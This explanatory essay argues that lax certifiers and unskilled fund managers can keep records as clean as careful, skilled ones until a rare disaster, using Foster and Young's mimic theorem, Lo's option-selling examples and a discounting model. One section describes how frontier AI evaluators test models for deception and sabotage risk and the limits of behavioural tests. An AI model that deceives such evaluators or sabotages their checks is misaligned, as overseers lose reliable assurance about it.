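# Hidden tail risk and why lax certifiers look like careful ones until disaster

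## Certifiers, track records and rare disasters

A certifier examines a product, firm or system and gives others a verdict on it. Auditors do this for company accounts, inspectors for boilers and bridges, test laboratories for toasters, and a small group of organisations now does it for artificial intelligence (AI). A careful certifier does the costly checking that its verdict implies. A lax one skips some of it, sometimes knowingly and sometimes because its staff have persuaded themselves that it was a formality. Where disasters are rare, both kinds have the same public record of years of approvals with little going wrong afterwards.

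The public judges certifiers mostly by their track records, which is a problem if a lax certifier's record looks like a careful one's until disaster strikes. Economists have proved something similar about fund managers, showing that a manager without skill can copy a skilled rival's returns by secretly taking a small risk of ruin. Extending that result to certifiers, and to the people who test AI systems, relies on an argument rather than a theorem, and some of the argument's premises could be false.

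### A verdict that others cannot check

People pay for certificates so that they do not have to check for themselves, and hardly any shopper repeats a certifier's tests. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law article on why certifiers fail so regularly, reports that Underwriters Laboratories, the leading American product-safety firm, tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and authorised its mark on 20 billion items.

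The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why buyers and sellers want such a service. Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then withdraw, the average falls, and the process repeats until only the bad cars, or "lemons", are left. A trusted examiner can prevent this by identifying the good cars. Barnett warns that the same problem can arise among certifiers. If buyers cannot tell good certifiers from bad ones, the bad ones can issue certificates that look the same, and the good ones have less reason to stay good.

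Buyers often cannot find out whether a certifier was careful. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses credence goods, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A motorist whose car runs again after a repair still cannot tell whether the mechanic did more than the car required. The buyer of a boiler certificate may learn even less, since the boiler worked before the inspection and works after it. Barnett places certificates partly in this class. A reader may notice that an audit report is sloppy, and a scandal may come out years later, but some of the quality never comes to light. He therefore cautions against inferring good work from the absence of irregularities.

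In February 2010, New York City arrested a fire department inspector on charges of reporting that he had inspected 19 boilers in Queens when he had inspected none. He filled in the forms while sitting in his car, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Arrests FDNY Fire Prevention Inspector on Charges of Falsifying Inspection Reports* (2010). These were accusations, not findings of a court. The fire department noticed within days that something was wrong and reported the matter itself. If it had not, the 19 boilers would have carried the same valid stickers as boilers that had been examined, and in all likelihood they would have gone on heating the buildings.

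Tenants in such a building face a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, that stays hidden until the loss occurs. A disaster here means a severe harm that people publicly trace to something the certifier passed. If a fire destroys the building and investigators never settle what started it, the inspector's standing does not change. A certifier's track record is the public history of its verdicts and what followed, and it is clean if it contains no disaster. Because disasters are rare, an inspector who passes buildings without leaving the car can keep a clean record for a very long time.

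### Why skip the work, and why reputation is supposed to prevent it

Certifiers skip checks because checking takes time, which is much of the cost of an inspection, and because it produces bad news, which clients dislike. In many trades the client pays the certifier. Barnett considers the pressure to "go easy" inherent wherever the certified party pays, and adds that an individual employee can gain from a lenient verdict while the whole firm bears the damage to its reputation. The users of certificates do not always push for rigour either, since investors ask for less of it when a market is booming.

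The simple reply to all this is that a certifier has little to sell except its good name. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) contains the standard version of the trade-off, in which a long-lived certifier weighs a quick gain from passing something bad against the regular profits it would lose once buyers found out. Several American federal courts have reasoned similarly. Barnett notes that in cases such as DiLeo v. Ernst & Young (1990), they dismissed claims that outside auditors had aided a client's fraud unless the plaintiffs could show that the auditor actually knew, reasoning that a firm with many clients would be irrational to risk its reputation for one of them. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, made a similar argument in *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*, telling Knowledge at Wharton that partners would generally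 never approve something improper for a large fee because their firm's reputation mattered too much.

This side of the argument has evidence behind it as well as self-interest. One study, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?*, used large accruals (the gap between a company's reported earnings and its cash flow) as a sign of lenient accounting. It found that audit firms were more careful with a client's books when that client provided a large share of their revenue. The researchers thought concern for reputation was the best explanation.

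But accruals can be calculated from the accounts that companies publish every year, so outsiders can measure that kind of leniency without waiting for a company to collapse. Similarly, in the 2013 model, consumers learn a product's true quality when they use it, and any mismatch with the certificate exposes the certifier. However, users don't learn about a hidden crack in a boiler that never bursts. Reputation may well discipline a certifier for faults that users notice in ordinary use and do very little about those that surface once in a generation.

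Concern for reputation can even make a certifier less informative. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2017) models a certifier with no competitors, whose greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but sometimes repels sellers of bad ones, who also pay fees. The certifier's profit can therefore be highest when its reputation for accuracy is middling, and a certifier with a better reputation than that has a motive to become less informative. A second certifier entering the market weakens this motive if each seller goes to only one certifier, but may strengthen it if sellers collect several certificates.

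### Lax, unlucky and unskilled

If a certified boiler bursts and injures people, the inspector may have been lax, careful but unlucky, or honest but unskilled. A lax inspector may have skipped the check that would have found the crack. A careful inspector could have missed it because good inspections sometimes miss such cracks, or because it formed a month after the visit. An unskilled inspector could have gone through every step in good faith without the training or tools to recognise a crack.

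Bad tools are a realistic possibility. In 2021 an external audit uncovered falsified calibration certificates for testing equipment connected with nuclear power plants, and two men were later sentenced (Justice Department, *Two Men Sentenced for Falsifying Documents*, 2024). An inspector who trusts a wrongly calibrated gauge can follow the manual exactly and still pass a part that should fail.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer separate hidden ability from hidden effort in a footnote and set both aside as problems that are not peculiar to credence goods. The separation matters for certification because the remedies differ. Money and penalties can change how hard a certifier works, but they cannot quickly make an incapable one capable, though they may drive it out of business. Punishing an unlucky certifier as though it had been lax mostly makes the trade less attractive to careful people. The comparison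 with finance is also loose here, because the impostor among the fund managers has no skill, while a lax certifier may have plenty and not use it.

Self-deception makes the distinction between lax and unskilled certifiers less clear. A laboratory may keep using a test that its own staff suspect is weak, and never spend the money to find out. Even if the staff perform each step conscientiously, the laboratory counts as lax, because a verdict of "safe" implies that somebody has reason to trust the method, and the laboratory has skipped that part of the checking.

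All of these certifiers can have clean records before a disaster and the same failure on them after one. An investigator with access to the files can sometimes tell them apart, but files can be faked. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two men with faking X-ray tests of welds on natural gas pipelines in and around New York City. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *Safety Inspectors Charged With Fabricating Hundreds Of Gas Pipeline Test Results* that the men would typically X-ray one weld twice and pass off the second set of films as pictures of another weld, a practice the trade calls "radaring". If the allegation is true, every weld had its film and the paperwork appeared to be in order.

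### Who tests frontier AI

AI systems have certifiers too, though few issue formal certificates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as of December 2025 for "frontier" systems, the general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. The AI evaluators, meaning certifiers that test AI models or audit their developers, then included private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government bodies have tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then addressed. Staff of METR and Apollo Research are among the paper's many authors, so it is partly the field's view of itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluators by whether they are the developer's own staff,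 outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, or independent of it. Most outsiders can only put questions to the model as an ordinary user would. Their verdict usually appears as a passage in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and risks. It typically concerns what the model could do in tests or, increasingly, whether it tended to deceive. These passages often omit the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. METR's review of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models is closer to an auditor's opinion, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Apollo Research's own *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists false confidence among the risks of auditing and notes that tests of behaviour cannot guarantee safety. An evaluator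 that "passes" a model has often only examined it and raised no alarm before its release.

### What the argument depends on

A lax certifier can prosper unnoticed only if four conditions hold: disasters are rare, the public judges certifiers by outcomes, laxity is profitable in the meantime, and punishment afterwards is limited. How well each condition holds varies by trade.

Serious boiler accidents are rare. Technical Safety BC, which oversees such equipment in British Columbia, reports in *Boilers, Pressure Vessels, and Refrigeration* that there were 71,214 active operating permits for boilers, pressure vessels and refrigeration plants in 2025, and 50 reported incidents. It ranked two of the incidents as major and none as severe, with 17 still under assessment. That is roughly one major incident for every 35,600 permits, so an inspector responsible for 500 of them would wait about 70 years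 for one. Yet 1,121 of the 4,236 in-person inspections, more than a quarter, ended in a fail. Inspectors may pick out the equipment that worries them most, which would make the true share of faulty equipment lower, but faults are still far more common than serious harm. Under those conditions, a skipped inspection goes unnoticed. These figures come from a province where inspections take place, however. Uninspected boilers would do worse, and the larger that difference is, the weaker the argument.

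Barnett argues that people judge certifiers by past outcomes because this is easier than evaluating quality directly. Governments, too, often respond to outcomes. Brundage and colleagues recall that pharmaceutical approval before sale became compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 had killed over 100 people. They also give a counterexample from the young American aviation industry, whose leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, with its compulsory certification, because they thought air travel could not grow commercially without it. People can therefore care about how checking is done before a disaster forces them to, at least when they stand to make money from it.

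Laxity pays in the meantime largely because each skipped check saves money at once, while any harm comes later. If the New York prosecutors are right, the utility paid for sham weld tests from about 2016 to 2023. They charge the two men with fraud, not with causing a leak or explosion. Only the cases that somebody caught can be studied, so nobody can tell from examples like these how common the practice is or how long it usually lasts.

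If laxity saves a certifier $50,000 a year and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster each year, the penalty for a disaster has to exceed $50 million before being careful is cheaper on average. Many certifiers do not have $50 million to lose. Their customers may also stay, because there are few trusted rivals and it takes years to build a reputation. Barnett concludes that an established certifier can let its quality slip, but only until users would rather switch, check for themselves or leave the market.

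Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, did not survive the scandal over Enron's accounts, but other large audit firms have come through serious failures with their clients still in place. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* points out that KPMG kept its eligibility for federal contracts after a record fine over tax shelter crimes in 2005, and continued to audit the US Treasury and Citigroup. The insurer AIG, by then under government ownership, repeatedly rehired PwC, although PwC had missed the build-up of risk that led to the takeover.

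## How an unskilled fund manager copies a skilled one's record

Fund managers, like the audit firms that kept their clients after serious failures, can lose far less in a disaster than the people who relied on them. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, explained how this affects managers' risk-taking in *The Greenspan Era* (2005), a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

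In the 1950s and 1960s, he said, bank managers drew a mostly fixed salary, with little extra in good years. Depositors could start a run if the management looked incompetent or crooked, so bankers were extremely cautious. Investment fund managers, by contrast, are paid according to their returns, often compared with those of rivals, and the amount of money in the fund. American mutual funds with good returns attract a lot of new money, while funds with bad returns lose much less, because investors are slow to leave. A manager's pay therefore rises steeply after good results and falls gently after bad ones, a pattern economists call convex.

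A manager on such terms profits from taking risks that rarely go wrong, especially if investors cannot see them. In Rajan's example, a manager collects premiums for guaranteeing somebody else's debt. As long as the borrower pays, his returns look better than his rivals' and no more volatile. Investors learn of the risk only when the borrower defaults, which is too late. Rajan warned that "the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk".

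Investors could in principle write contracts that discourage this, but Rajan thought they might have too little reason to. A good run brings in new money, which lowers average costs for the investors already in the fund. A manager who followed the crowd into a disaster can also easily find another job by blaming the general crash. Rajan presented this as a worry and said nobody would know how serious it was until something tested the system.

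Later research on hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for large investors, supports the argument about pay. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, in work summarised by CAIA, a professional association for specialists in such investments, found that managers whose contracts gave them about 20% of profits in effect kept about 50%. Investors could not set losses in one fund against fees they owed to another, and the relationship often ended after a loss, before the manager had earned the money back. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* (Chondrogiannis et al., 2022) reaches a related result in a model, in which sudden price jumps create a conflict of interest between managers with one-sided bonuses and their investors.

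### Capital Decimation Partners

Selling put options on the stock market is much like selling Rajan's guarantee. A put option pays its holder if a share or an index falls below an agreed level, called the strike price, by a certain date, so whoever sells one is insuring the buyer against a fall. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, used actual market prices to calculate what a hypothetical fund would have earned by doing nothing but selling puts. The fund, which he called Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million. Each month it sold put options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, with strike prices about 7% below the current level and that expired within three months.

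| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |

The $10 million would have grown to about $282 million. Investors use the Sharpe ratio to judge their return for the risk they bear. It divides a fund's return above the safe rate by how much that return varies. The fund's ratio was twice the index's, because the ratio counts only variation that has already happened.

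The fund's one bad spell came in August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2% after Russia defaulted on its government debt. It gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have read this as evidence that the manager knew how to handle a crisis.

The danger is clearer from Lo's list of the fund's positions. In December 1991 the fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike price of 360 while the index stood at 387. Those contracts insured about $83 million of shares, and the fund had $10 million in capital. If the index had fallen about 19% by the time the options expired, the payouts would have used up all of that capital. The index had fallen by more than that on a single day in October 1987. No such fall happened in the eight years Lo covered, so the fund survived.

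Past returns are a poor guide to how often such a fall will happen. Lo calculated that if an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, an observer who counts occurrences needs 475 years of data to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point.

### Copying any record one chooses

Lo's rule produces an excellent record, but the manager can't control its monthly returns. In their working paper *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved that a manager with no skill, whom they call a mimic, has a chance of reproducing the returns of any skilled manager he picks without knowing how that manager earns them. They also showed how to calculate the probability that the mimic succeeds.

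The idea comes from game theory. In 1974 the mathematician David Gale proved that the first player in the board game Chomp has a winning strategy, although he could not say what it was. If the second player had one, the first player could steal it and win instead. In Foster and Young's version, an unskilled fund manager copies a skilled manager's results instead of a player's moves.

In the March 2008 version of their paper, Foster and Young explain the method with a man named Oz, who opens a fund with $100 million. He promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year. On the first business day of the year he sells 111 options. Each pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as the S&P 500 rising by more than a certain amount, happens by December. The buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per option. Oz now has about $111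 million, enough to pay every buyer, and he puts it all into Treasury bills.

Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, the options expire worthless, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5%. One time in ten the buyers collect their $111 million and the investors keep only the interest, about $4.5 million. Oz charges "two and twenty", the customary hedge fund fee of 2% of the money under management each year plus 20% of returns above the benchmark. His expected earnings over five years exceed $19 million. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and if he then closes the fund, nobody will ever find out what he did.

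The theorem generalizes this story. Foster and Young express an excess return as a multiple x of the benchmark, so a mimic who wants to beat the benchmark by 10% this year needs x = 1.10. He chooses an option that pays $1 if the market is below some level on a certain day and nothing otherwise, and he sets the level so that the option sells for 1 − 1/x dollars, or about 9.1 cents when x is 1.10.

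If the fund holds w dollars, he sells xw of these options and collects xw(1 − 1/x), or xw − w, in premiums. The fund then holds xw dollars, which is also the most he can owe. With $100 million, for example, he sells 110 million options, collects $10 million, and holds $110 million against possible claims of $110 million. If the market stays above the chosen level, the fund is x times its former size, and otherwise all of its money goes to the option buyers.

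The probability of ruin is at most the price of the option. The standard Black–Scholes formula prices an option as if shares grew at the safe rate of interest. In the model, shares grow faster than that on average, so they end below the chosen level less often than the price implies. An option that sells for 1 − 1/x therefore pays out with probability at most 1 − 1/x, and the mimic succeeds with probability at least 1/x.

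He needs to do this only once in each reporting period, and it can take a single day. The rest of the time he can hold the benchmark. If the benchmark is risky, such as a share index, he sells options that pay out in shares instead of dollars, which multiplies the number of shares he owns by x. His record then follows the index, with the excess return on top.

Over several years the probabilities multiply. To match a series of excess returns x₁, x₂ and so on up to year T, none of them below the benchmark, the mimic has a probability of success of at least

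1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For 10% a year over ten years the product is 2.594, so he lasts the full ten years with a probability of at least 38.6%. In the March 2008 version Foster and Young give the odds for other cases:

| Excess return faked each year | Still undetected after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
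| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A mimic takes much less risk by claiming a small excess return. One who claims to beat the benchmark by 3% a year will more likely than not still have a clean record after 20 years, while one who claims 20% will probably be out of business within five. Foster and Young later based a statistical test of track records on the same inequality.

More frequent reports would not help investors. A manager who must report daily needs to beat the benchmark by only about 0.026% each day to reach 10% a year. His daily chance of ruin is tiny, but over 365 days it compounds to the same yearly risk as before.

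An unskilled manager may honestly believe he has found a clever trade when he has only found a way to sell insurance. Foster and Young treat him exactly like a con artist because his investors face the same odds.

### What the mimic earns

The theorem also covers fees. Foster and Young define a manager's "take" as his expected fee divided by the expected return he delivers. Suppose the benchmark grows by a factor of y in a year and the contract pays a fee φ to a manager who delivers x times the benchmark return. A skilled manager, who delivers xy for certain, has a take of φ/(xy). The mimic receives the same fee with a probability of at least 1/x and delivers, on average, only y, so his take is also at least φ/(xy). The argument requires that the contract never make the manager pay anything back.

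The skilled manager still earns more in dollars, because his fund really grows. Foster and Young compare the two managers over ten years, using a $100 million fund, a safe return of 5% and excess returns of 10%. The skilled manager turns each dollar into 1.10 × 1.05 = $1.155 a year before fees. His two-and-twenty fee is 2% of that $1.155, or 2.31 cents, plus 20% of the 10.5 cents by which he beat the safe return, or 2.1 cents. The total is 4.41 cents for each dollar in the fund at the start of the year.

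Foster and Young give this as 4.4% of year-end value, but their figure combines percentages of two different amounts. The correct share of year-end value is 3.8%, which reduces the skilled manager's ten-year total from their "over $80 million" to about $74 million. The mimic's expected total is about $42 million, close to their figure of somewhat more than $40 million.

That $42 million averages very different outcomes. In about one case in eleven the mimic fails in his first year and collects nothing, and in about four cases in ten he collects fees on a fast-growing fund for a decade. On average, his investors earn the return on government bonds minus his fees, so they would have done better to buy the bonds themselves.

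New money makes mimicry even more attractive, because the mimic's record is identical to the skilled manager's until the crash and so draws in new investors at the same rate. Foster and Young say they cannot solve for the equilibrium in a real market, so they do not claim to know how many mimics there would be or how much each would earn once they all competed for investors. Their theorem only compares one manager's earnings with another's.

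### Four reforms of managers' pay

Since the trouble starts with pay, the natural response is to change the contract. Foster and Young examine four proposals.

Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, a rule that the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds the highest value it has ever reached. This keeps investors from paying twice for the same gains. It doesn't affect a mimic who keeps the money in Treasury bills and sells options against them, because his fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses.

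Postponing the bonus until the fund closes seems more promising, since a manager then gets it only if the fund survives. In the example with 10% excess returns, a mimic's fund that survives ten years grows to $352 million after the 2% management fees, and the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young present that figure as the expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the chance of a crash. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. At 5% interest, that is worth about $10 million today, not the $26 million they give.

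Their conclusion is more reliable than the figure. The mimic also collects management fees worth about $24 million in expectation, so before discounting he can expect around $41 million in total, almost as much as he would with yearly bonuses. Each extra year divides his chance of survival and multiplies the value of a surviving fund by the same factor. Postponement makes the bonus worth less to an impatient manager, and it also deters one who would hate to work ten years for a bonus he will probably never see.

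Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic can open several funds that appear to have separate managers and make an independent gamble in each. This would bring his actual earnings close to the average, though he would need accomplices or a lot of paperwork. Mandatory pay deferral may have other drawbacks. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp model rules on bankers' pay and conclude that strict deferral requirements backfire. They also work out when regulators should not require deferral.

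Rajan had suggested making managers invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they manage, and leave it there until a year after they quit. He added that it was no panacea, because the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had owned large stakes in their firm. Foster and Young's algebra supports his caution. Suppose the manager must own a fraction θ of the fund, and let P stand for the product of all the excess returns, 2.594 in the example. Measured against the benchmark, and per dollar in the fund, the skilled manager ends with

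θP + (1 − θ)φ,

which is his own share of the growth plus the fees he charges everyone else. The mimic expects

θ + (1 − θ)φ/P.

The mimic's total is 1/P of the skilled manager's, whatever the size of θ, and the ratio is the same with no stake. Requiring a stake therefore doesn't change how well off the mimic is relative to the skilled manager, because the mimic's own money in the fund is a fair bet that on average matches the benchmark.

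This depends heavily on assuming that the manager cares only about averages. Most people would not take a fair bet with their life savings, and a stake that large ought to frighten off some mimics. But the stake would work only if managers could not cancel it out with private trades in options, and Foster and Young think they easily could.

### Why penalties keep out the skilled as well

Foster and Young show that any penalty large enough to deter a mimic also drives away the skilled manager he imitates. They still regard penalties as the most satisfactory reform in theory, because a mimic who had to pay for the losses he caused should no longer find the scheme worthwhile.

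P is again the factor by which the skilled manager can beat the benchmark over the life of the fund. All sums are relative to the benchmark, so a dollar in safe assets counts as a dollar at the end. Per dollar invested, the contract pays the manager φ if the fund delivers P and can charge him up to δ if it does badly. A manager whose fund crashes may have no money left, so the penalty is credible only if he puts δ in escrow at the start, where a third party holds it until the fund closes.

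If the skilled manager accepts, he gets his deposit back with the fee and ends with δ + φ. If he declines, he can invest the δ himself, using the same skill, and end with δP. So he accepts only if δ + φ is greater than δP, which means

φ > δ(P − 1).

The mimic earns φ with a probability of 1/P. The rest of the time he loses his deposit, or part of it. He has no skill, so his deposit would have earned nothing above the benchmark elsewhere, and a mimic who cares only about averages accepts if

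φ/P − δ(1 − 1/P) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by P and rearranging gives

φ > δ(P − 1).

The mimic and the skilled manager refuse under the same conditions, so any fee low enough, or deposit high enough, to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager.

Suppose investors put $100 million into the fund for ten years and demand a deposit of $10 million. The skilled manager could turn that $10 million into $25.9 million on his own, so he wants a fee of more than $15.9 million. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the $10 million, so the bet is also worth taking for him when the fee exceeds $15.9 million. Doubling the deposit doubles both thresholds. Greater skill increases the amount the skilled manager gives up by posting the deposit, and it increases the odds against the mimic in the same proportion.

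The proof assumes that the skilled manager could also have earned his excess return on the deposit. Some strategies work only on a limited scale, for example because they involve small companies whose share prices move when anyone buys a lot. A manager who already has more savings than his strategy can absorb would give up only the ordinary return on the money in escrow. He would accept almost any fee, and a large enough deposit would then deter mimics but not him. The assumption also matters for certifiers who post bonds, since careful inspection does not make an inspector's savings grow faster.

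The journal version, Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), goes further than the working paper and concludes that no method of paying managers can separate the skilled from the unskilled by their returns alone. It also adds clawbacks, which let investors reclaim bonuses they have already paid, to the list of reforms that do not prevent gaming. Foster and Young argue that postponed bonuses and clawbacks need to be combined with transparency about a manager's positions and strategies.

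### Looking at more than the returns

Foster and Young wrote in 2008 that Akerlof's "lemons" can be manufactured at will in a market of this kind. They compared it to a car market in which every car is unique, with its engine locked in a black box, and anyone can build a car that performs superbly until it breaks down completely.

The obvious remedy is to inspect the fund's books. Foster and Young admit that this would expose the scheme in the proof, because the books would show the options. They advise skilled managers to disclose more about their strategies and to give investors verifiable information about the risks. But Lo explains that managers guard their strategies because rivals might copy them.

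Lo's other invented fund shows that even a full list of holdings may not reveal the risk. Capital Decimation Partners II holds 500 securities, and Lo lists half a year of weekly positions in one of them, a share he calls XYZ. At the start XYZ trades at $40 and the fund holds 7,057 shares. Three weeks later the price is $36.50 and the fund holds 33,013. When the price has recovered to just over $40, the fund is down to 2,140 shares. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of somebody who has sold a two-year put option on XYZ with a strike price of $25, though the manager appears to be buying bargains when the price dips and selling when it recovers. The fund is in effect selling insurance against a collapse in the share price without trading any options. To notice this, an investor would have to study the fund's shares, cash and borrowing together for all 500 securities.

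Disclosure therefore needs a reader with the time and skill to interpret it. Foster and Young called it extremely challenging to design risk measures that nobody can get around with derivatives (options and similar contracts).

Some researchers have tried to improve the scores instead. Foster and Young cite Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), who showed how easily a manager without skill can raise his Sharpe ratio and other common measures, and looked for a measure that nobody could raise this way. Their measure roughly averages how a cautious investor would feel about each return, so one very large loss can outweigh a long run of gains. In the abstract of their 2010 paper, Foster and Young contrast such measures with pay and accept that some of them are "invulnerable to manipulation".

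The two findings are consistent because a scoring rule can punish more severely than a contract can. A score can fall without limit after a ruinous loss, whereas a manager can lose only what he has put up. But the guarantee applies to the average score over all possible outcomes, including the crash. A mimic who has not yet crashed has exactly the same returns as the skilled manager he copies, so any score computed from those returns must be the same for both.

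It may be easier to stop managers from gambling than to identify the ones with no skill. Foster and Young call the first problem "alignment" and the second "separation". *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) addresses alignment. The managers in its model may have real skill but can exaggerate it with trades that yield steady gains and, very rarely, a huge loss. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the date of a manager's bonus depends on his cumulative performance. A manager gambles when a good result adds more to his expected reward than an equally likely bad one takes away, and shifting the pay date can remove that difference. Their manager resembles a lax certifier more than Foster and Young's mimic does.

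### Whether real funds sell hidden insurance

Capital Decimation funds and Oz are both invented, but Lo has some evidence on whether real funds behave like them, from hedge fund indexes between January 1996 and November 1999. For each type of fund, he measured separately how much returns moved with the S&P 500 when the market rose and when it fell. The index of funds that invest in emerging-market shares gained only about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but lost about 1.49% for each 1% fall. Somebody who sells insurance against falling markets would have a similar pattern. However, the data cover less than four years and include the Russian default of 1998, which hurt anyone who held emerging-market shares, including honest managers.

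Agarwal and Naik (2004) looked for the pattern more directly by comparing hedge fund returns with those of simple option strategies. They found that many funds that trade in shares have payoffs like those from selling put options on the S&P 500 with strike prices well below the market. Foster and Young cite this result in a footnote but add that it does not prove that managers are consciously pursuing such strategies. In the March 2008 version, they had also written that sophisticated forms of Oz's scheme were probably in use, but offered no direct evidence.

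A fund whose returns resemble a put seller's does not prove that its manager meant to hide risk, because some ordinary investment strategies produce similar returns. When one company agrees to buy another, the target's shares usually trade slightly below the agreed price until the deal is complete. A fund that buys them earns a small, steady gain on each merger that goes through and loses heavily on each one that fails. Mergers are more likely to fail when the stock market is falling sharply, which is also when put sellers lose heavily.

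## How a lax certifier earns the same record as a careful one

Skipping checks is much like selling insurance against a market crash. A mimic collects option premiums now, and his fund collapses if the market falls far enough. A lax certifier saves wages and laboratory time now, attracts clients who want an easy pass, and may lose its business if something it passed causes a disaster. Until then, outsiders see the same uneventful years they would see from a careful certifier.

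Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, admitted that from about 1996 to 2015 its employees altered the results of tensile tests, in which a machine stretches a sample of metal until it tears. Sapa tested its own metal, so it was not an independent certifier, but hundreds of customers relied on its certificates much as they would on an independent certifier's. According to the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, the employees wanted to hide uneven quality, avoid scrapping metal and delaying production, improve profits, and earn bonuses that depended partly on output.

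Sapa's employees knew that the metal had failed, but a certifier can also skip the test and never find out. If the product happens to be sound, the skipped test makes no visible difference. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment about two auditors of the same company. Auditor A does almost no work and Auditor B carries out a thorough audit, but both issue a standard clean opinion. Serious errors are rare in the accounts of listed companies, so both opinions are probably correct, and A's cost less to produce.

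Doxey and colleagues believe that people should judge audits by their accuracy, and the thought experiment is a standard objection to that view. They reply that the objection is about accuracy over time. Outsiders can estimate accuracy over time for the market as a whole, because companies must announce corrections of serious errors. But for a single certifier, the difference between lax and careful work may take many years to appear.

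### An illustrative model

Suppose two certifiers each issue 20 certificates a year at $400,000 each. The careful certifier spends $300,000 of each fee on the work and keeps $100,000, while the lax one spends $100,000 and keeps $300,000. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster if the certifier is careful and a 1% chance if it is lax. A single disaster puts either certifier out of business.

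These numbers are made up for illustration. Risks this small are at least plausible, since *What do we know about audit quality?* (Francis, 2004), a review of 25 years of research, puts outright audit failures at "far less than 1% annually".

A certifier that runs a risk p with each certificate still has a clean record after n certificates with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the lax certifier's first year, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

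| Certificates issued | Years in business | Careful certifier still has a clean record | Lax certifier still has a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 90% | 37% |
| 200 | 10 | 82% | 13% |

More than a third of lax certifiers would therefore go five years without a disaster. A mimic who fakes an excess return of 20% a year has a similar chance, 40%, of lasting that long. Nearly one in ten careful certifiers would have a disaster in that time through bad luck.

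### When laxity pays

An identical record does not by itself make laxity more profitable. The careful certifier can expect to issue 1,000 certificates over 50 years before a disaster, earning $100 million. The lax one can expect to issue 100 over five years, earning $30 million. An owner who valued distant profits as highly as immediate ones would choose to be careful. Foster and Young similarly concede that a fund manager who wants to build a long-term reputation may not want to take the mimic's gamble.

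Most owners would rather have a dollar now than a dollar in ten years, however. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. Let d be the discount rate per certificate, so that a dollar due with the next certificate is worth 1/(1 + d) dollars today. If a certifier earns a profit of π on each certificate, its business has a value V, which consists of today's profit plus the discounted value of the same business one certificate later, if no disaster happens in between:

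V = π + (1 − p)V/(1 + d).

Solving for V gives

V = π(1 + d)/(p + d).

Let m be the lax certifier's profit divided by the careful certifier's, which is three in this example. The lax business is worth more if

m/(lax risk + d) > 1/(careful risk + d),

which rearranges to

d > (lax risk − m × careful risk)/(m − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even discount rate. Here it is (0.01 − 3 × 0.001)/2, or 0.35% per certificate. With 20 certificates a year, that is about 7% annually. An owner with a higher discount rate does better by being lax, and many companies expect more than 7% a year from their investments.

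Considering one shortcut at a time gives the same result. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the careful certifier's future business is worth about $28.6 million. Skimping on one certificate saves $200,000 but raises the chance of losing that business by 0.9 percentage points, which costs about $257,000 on average, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. At 10% a year, the future business is worth only $16.7 million, and the shortcut is worth taking because its average cost falls to about $150,000.

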